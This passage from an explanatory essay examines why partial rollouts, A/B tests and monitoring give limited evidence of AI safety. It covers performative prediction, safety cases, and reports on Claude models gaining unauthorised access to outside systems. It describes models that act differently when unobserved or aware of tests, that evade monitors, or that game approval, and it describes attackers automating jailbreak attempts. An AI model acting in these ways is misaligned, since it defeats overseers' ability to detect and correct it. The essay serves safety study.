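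Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. By the rule of three, zero cases in 20,589 visits is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 6,900. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so harm at that rate would occur about once a week if every clinician had the tool. This upper limit assumes that staff recognised and reported every case.

Some details narrow the claim about errors further:

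- The graders read notes and did not watch the visits. AI Consult also flags poor documentation, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down.
- GPT-4.1, used as a grader, found larger reductions than the doctors did: 22% for treatment errors and 19% for diagnostic errors. A developer that relied on the automated grader would have overstated the benefit if the doctors were right.
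- The groups weren't perfectly balanced. Some clinicians left after the random draw but before the rollout, and one region supplied 43% of the visits with the tool but 34% of those without it.
- OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The study also measured the combined effect of the model and a campaign to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved than clinicians in shadow mode would have. Penda then added coaching, chose a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The reduction in errors then grew. Another network that installs the same model without this campaign has little reason to expect the same result.

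Clinicians with the tool may also have influenced colleagues without it. Over the study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among those with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. If they passed on what they learned, the study underestimated the tool's effect.

### From 1% of users to everyone

A random 1% of today's users represents today's users, but a public launch attracts new ones, and a better model invites new uses. If the developer knows how each kind of use will grow, it can recalculate the result:

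difference after full release = sum over kinds of use of (share of messages after release) × (difference for that use)

Suppose the candidate causes 0.5 fewer harms per 100,000 messages than the current model when it answers questions, but 4 more per 100,000 when it acts in a user's accounts. Messages that involve such actions make up 5% of the total in the test and 20% a year later.

in the test: 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 4 ≈ −0.3

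a year later: 0.80 × (−0.5) + 0.20 × 4 = +0.4

The candidate goes from being safer than the current model to being more harmful, although neither model has changed. The developer can anticipate this reversal only if it reports the two kinds of use separately and has enough data on both.

Reweighting can't correct for a use that was absent from the test. If nobody in the canary group could connect the assistant to a bank account, the test can't show what it does with one. Sheahan argues that some failures inevitably appear only under the full range of real-world use. A larger number of users can also cause a fault on its own. At Penda, AI Consult became much slower as more clinicians used it at once, which testing before the rollout hadn't revealed. Engineers had to rework the software before alerts arrived in time to be useful.

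Attackers further widen the gap between a small test and a public release because they look for cases that ordinary users rarely meet. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts. A user who asks one forbidden question will almost certainly get a refusal, but someone who automates 10,000 varied attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent, and can then reuse whatever worked. A failure rate measured on a few thousand curious users is therefore a poor guide to what determined people will obtain. Testers paid to attack the model give better evidence on this than a larger canary group would.

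A model may also behave differently only under a particular condition, such as when it has access to some system or judges that nobody is checking its work. If the condition never arises in the canary group, a model with this behaviour and a model without it will produce the same logs. Collecting more of the same traffic can fix low statistical power, but not this problem. The developer has to create the condition deliberately or examine the model's internals.

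A model that can recognise tests may respond differently to a staged condition than to a real one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two related limitations of its argument: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### When a model changes the behaviour it is judged on

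Machine learning usually assumes that the data exist independently of the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when a model's predictions affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the real example of the property site Zillow, whose price estimates directly affect what houses sell for.

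Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying model θ, and define the model's "performative risk" as its average loss on those data. They also define a "decoupled" risk, in which one model produces the data and another is judged on them. Write *R*(A, B) for the harm rate when people have adapted to model A and model B answers them. The full-rollout effect then splits into two parts:

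*R*(new, new) − *R*(current, current) = [*R*(current, new) − *R*(current, current)] + [*R*(new, new) − *R*(current, new)]

A replay estimates the first bracket, because it runs both models on conversations that people had with the current one. The second bracket is the harm caused by people changing what they ask and how much they trust the answers. Suppose *R*(current, current) is 1.0 per 100,000, *R*(current, new) is 0.6 and *R*(new, new) is 1.5. The replay shows the rate falling by 0.4, but the full rollout raises it by 0.5.

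An A/B test captures part of the second bracket, since its users have time to adapt to the candidate model. It misses changes that happen only when everyone has that model, such as a school rewriting its homework rules.

Retraining on new data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a version of the bank example, adapted from a coin-flip calculation by Perdomo and colleagues, 70% of high-risk applicants and 30% of low-risk ones would default if the bank treated everyone alike. The bank forecasts these figures and sets its interest rates based on them, and 74% of the high-risk group and 26% of the low-risk group then default. Retraining on these results moves the figures a little further apart, and they eventually settle at 75% and 25%, where the forecasts are correct. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable", because retraining no longer changes it.

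But a stable forecast isn't necessarily the best one, even by the bank's own measure. If the bank forecast default rates of 83% for high-risk applicants and 17% for low-risk ones, about 77% and 23% would default. Its forecasts would be wrong, yet its average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183, because more extreme outcomes are easier to predict. The bank would improve its score by pushing more high-risk applicants into default. Similarly, an assistant scored on user approval could raise its score by making people easier to please.

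Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function has a suitable shape (smooth and strongly convex) and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Large language models don't have loss functions of that shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining them will converge. The framework also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. But people's habits change from month to month, and Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates do too while a single model is in use.

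Declaring a model safe can change how much harm it does. If a developer announces that its rollout proved the assistant safe for medical questions, users like Maria may stop ringing their pharmacists, and the same rate of wrong answers will then hurt more people. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of the field, describes self-defeating traffic forecasts as a similar problem. It traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself. Three later scholars replied that an accurate forecast can exist in principle if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. To make one, the developer would have to predict the harm that will occur after people have heard its prediction.

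### Whether narrow claims are enough

A sceptic can argue that no rollout measures what the developer wants to know. The full-rollout effect is the difference between two worlds, only one of which will ever exist. Data from a partial rollout can estimate that difference only if people don't affect one another, old effects don't carry over, slow effects have had time to appear, and future users resemble present ones. For a widely used assistant, each of these assumptions is false to some degree, and adding users to the test doesn't make any of them more accurate.

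A rollout can't show that a model is safe, and it often can't support forecasts for the distant future, but most rollout decisions don't depend on either. Developers choosing whether to expand from 1% to 5% need to know whether the candidate is doing noticeably more harm now and whether they can still reverse the release if things get worse. Evidence that the candidate caused more false claims in the 1% group over the past two weeks is enough reason to stop, even if nobody knows what the figure would be at 100%.

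The developer can also calculate how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change its decision. Suppose a test finds that the candidate causes 1.0 fewer harms per 100,000 messages, with a margin of error of 0.6. Effects the test missed would have to add at least 0.4 harms per 100,000 messages before the candidate could be worse. If harm spreading between users could plausibly add 0.1, the developer can keep its decision. If it could add 2, the developer should assign whole organisations before going further.

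Each stage also lets the developer test its assumptions. Before expanding from 1% to 10%, it can write down the harm rate it expects at 10%, then compare it with the rate it observes. If the forecast is wrong, the developer has reason to distrust its forecast for 100%. Several correct forecasts give some reason for confidence, though they can't rule out a change that begins only when nearly everyone has the model.

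This reply works for harm that a developer can notice and stop, but not when a single event is catastrophic or can't be undone. A developer can withdraw a rude model within a day, but it can't take back weapon instructions that the model has already given to a user. For such harms, the developer needs other evidence before the first user gets the model.

### Safety cases and evidence from monitored use

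A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A rollout result can support one step of such an argument. For example, an A/B test could support the claim that false assurances about medicines will not become more common in the first month, if the safety case also states the assumptions behind that claim and what would prompt a reversal.

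OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies the idea before release. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

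卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the monitoring and review in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. Monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security vulnerability, triggers a plan for pausing all affected runs. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a "dissent report". Each senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run.

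These rules use monitoring mainly to find reasons to stop, which is the use the evidence supports best. After a serious incident, the guidelines also call for experiments on its cause. Researchers might remove one part of the training to see whether the misbehaviour disappears, or have the model repeat a step many times to see how often it goes wrong. Unlike a rollout, these experiments can support claims about why the model misbehaves.

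When monitoring finds no misbehaviour, the strength of that evidence depends on how much the monitoring covered. OpenAI was careful to say that it had "not observed" any serious evasion by its long-running model since restoring access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why that wording matters. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. While gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, which was by then about seven months old.

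Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search gave, but it relies on the scan to flag the right transcripts and on a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* concludes that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behaviour without the company knowing. Experience with earlier models is the basis for one of four arguments for this conclusion. The others draw on experience with training processes that Anthropic designed adversarially, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

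Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they can fail separately. Suppose there are four arguments, and each would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. All four would miss it only 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% of the time if their failures are independent, but the figure stays near 30% if they all fail whenever a model is good at hiding its aims.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect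 a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

A rollout without catastrophic harm does not show that a model is well aligned, because the model may not yet be able to cause a catastrophe. An A/B test between a model with this limitation and one that would never cause a catastrophe would find no difference in catastrophic harm, however many users took part.

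Limited capability may also not keep models safe for long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had access to much more of the company's private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research and development. If the next model is more capable, months of safe use of its predecessor are weaker evidence about what the new one will do.
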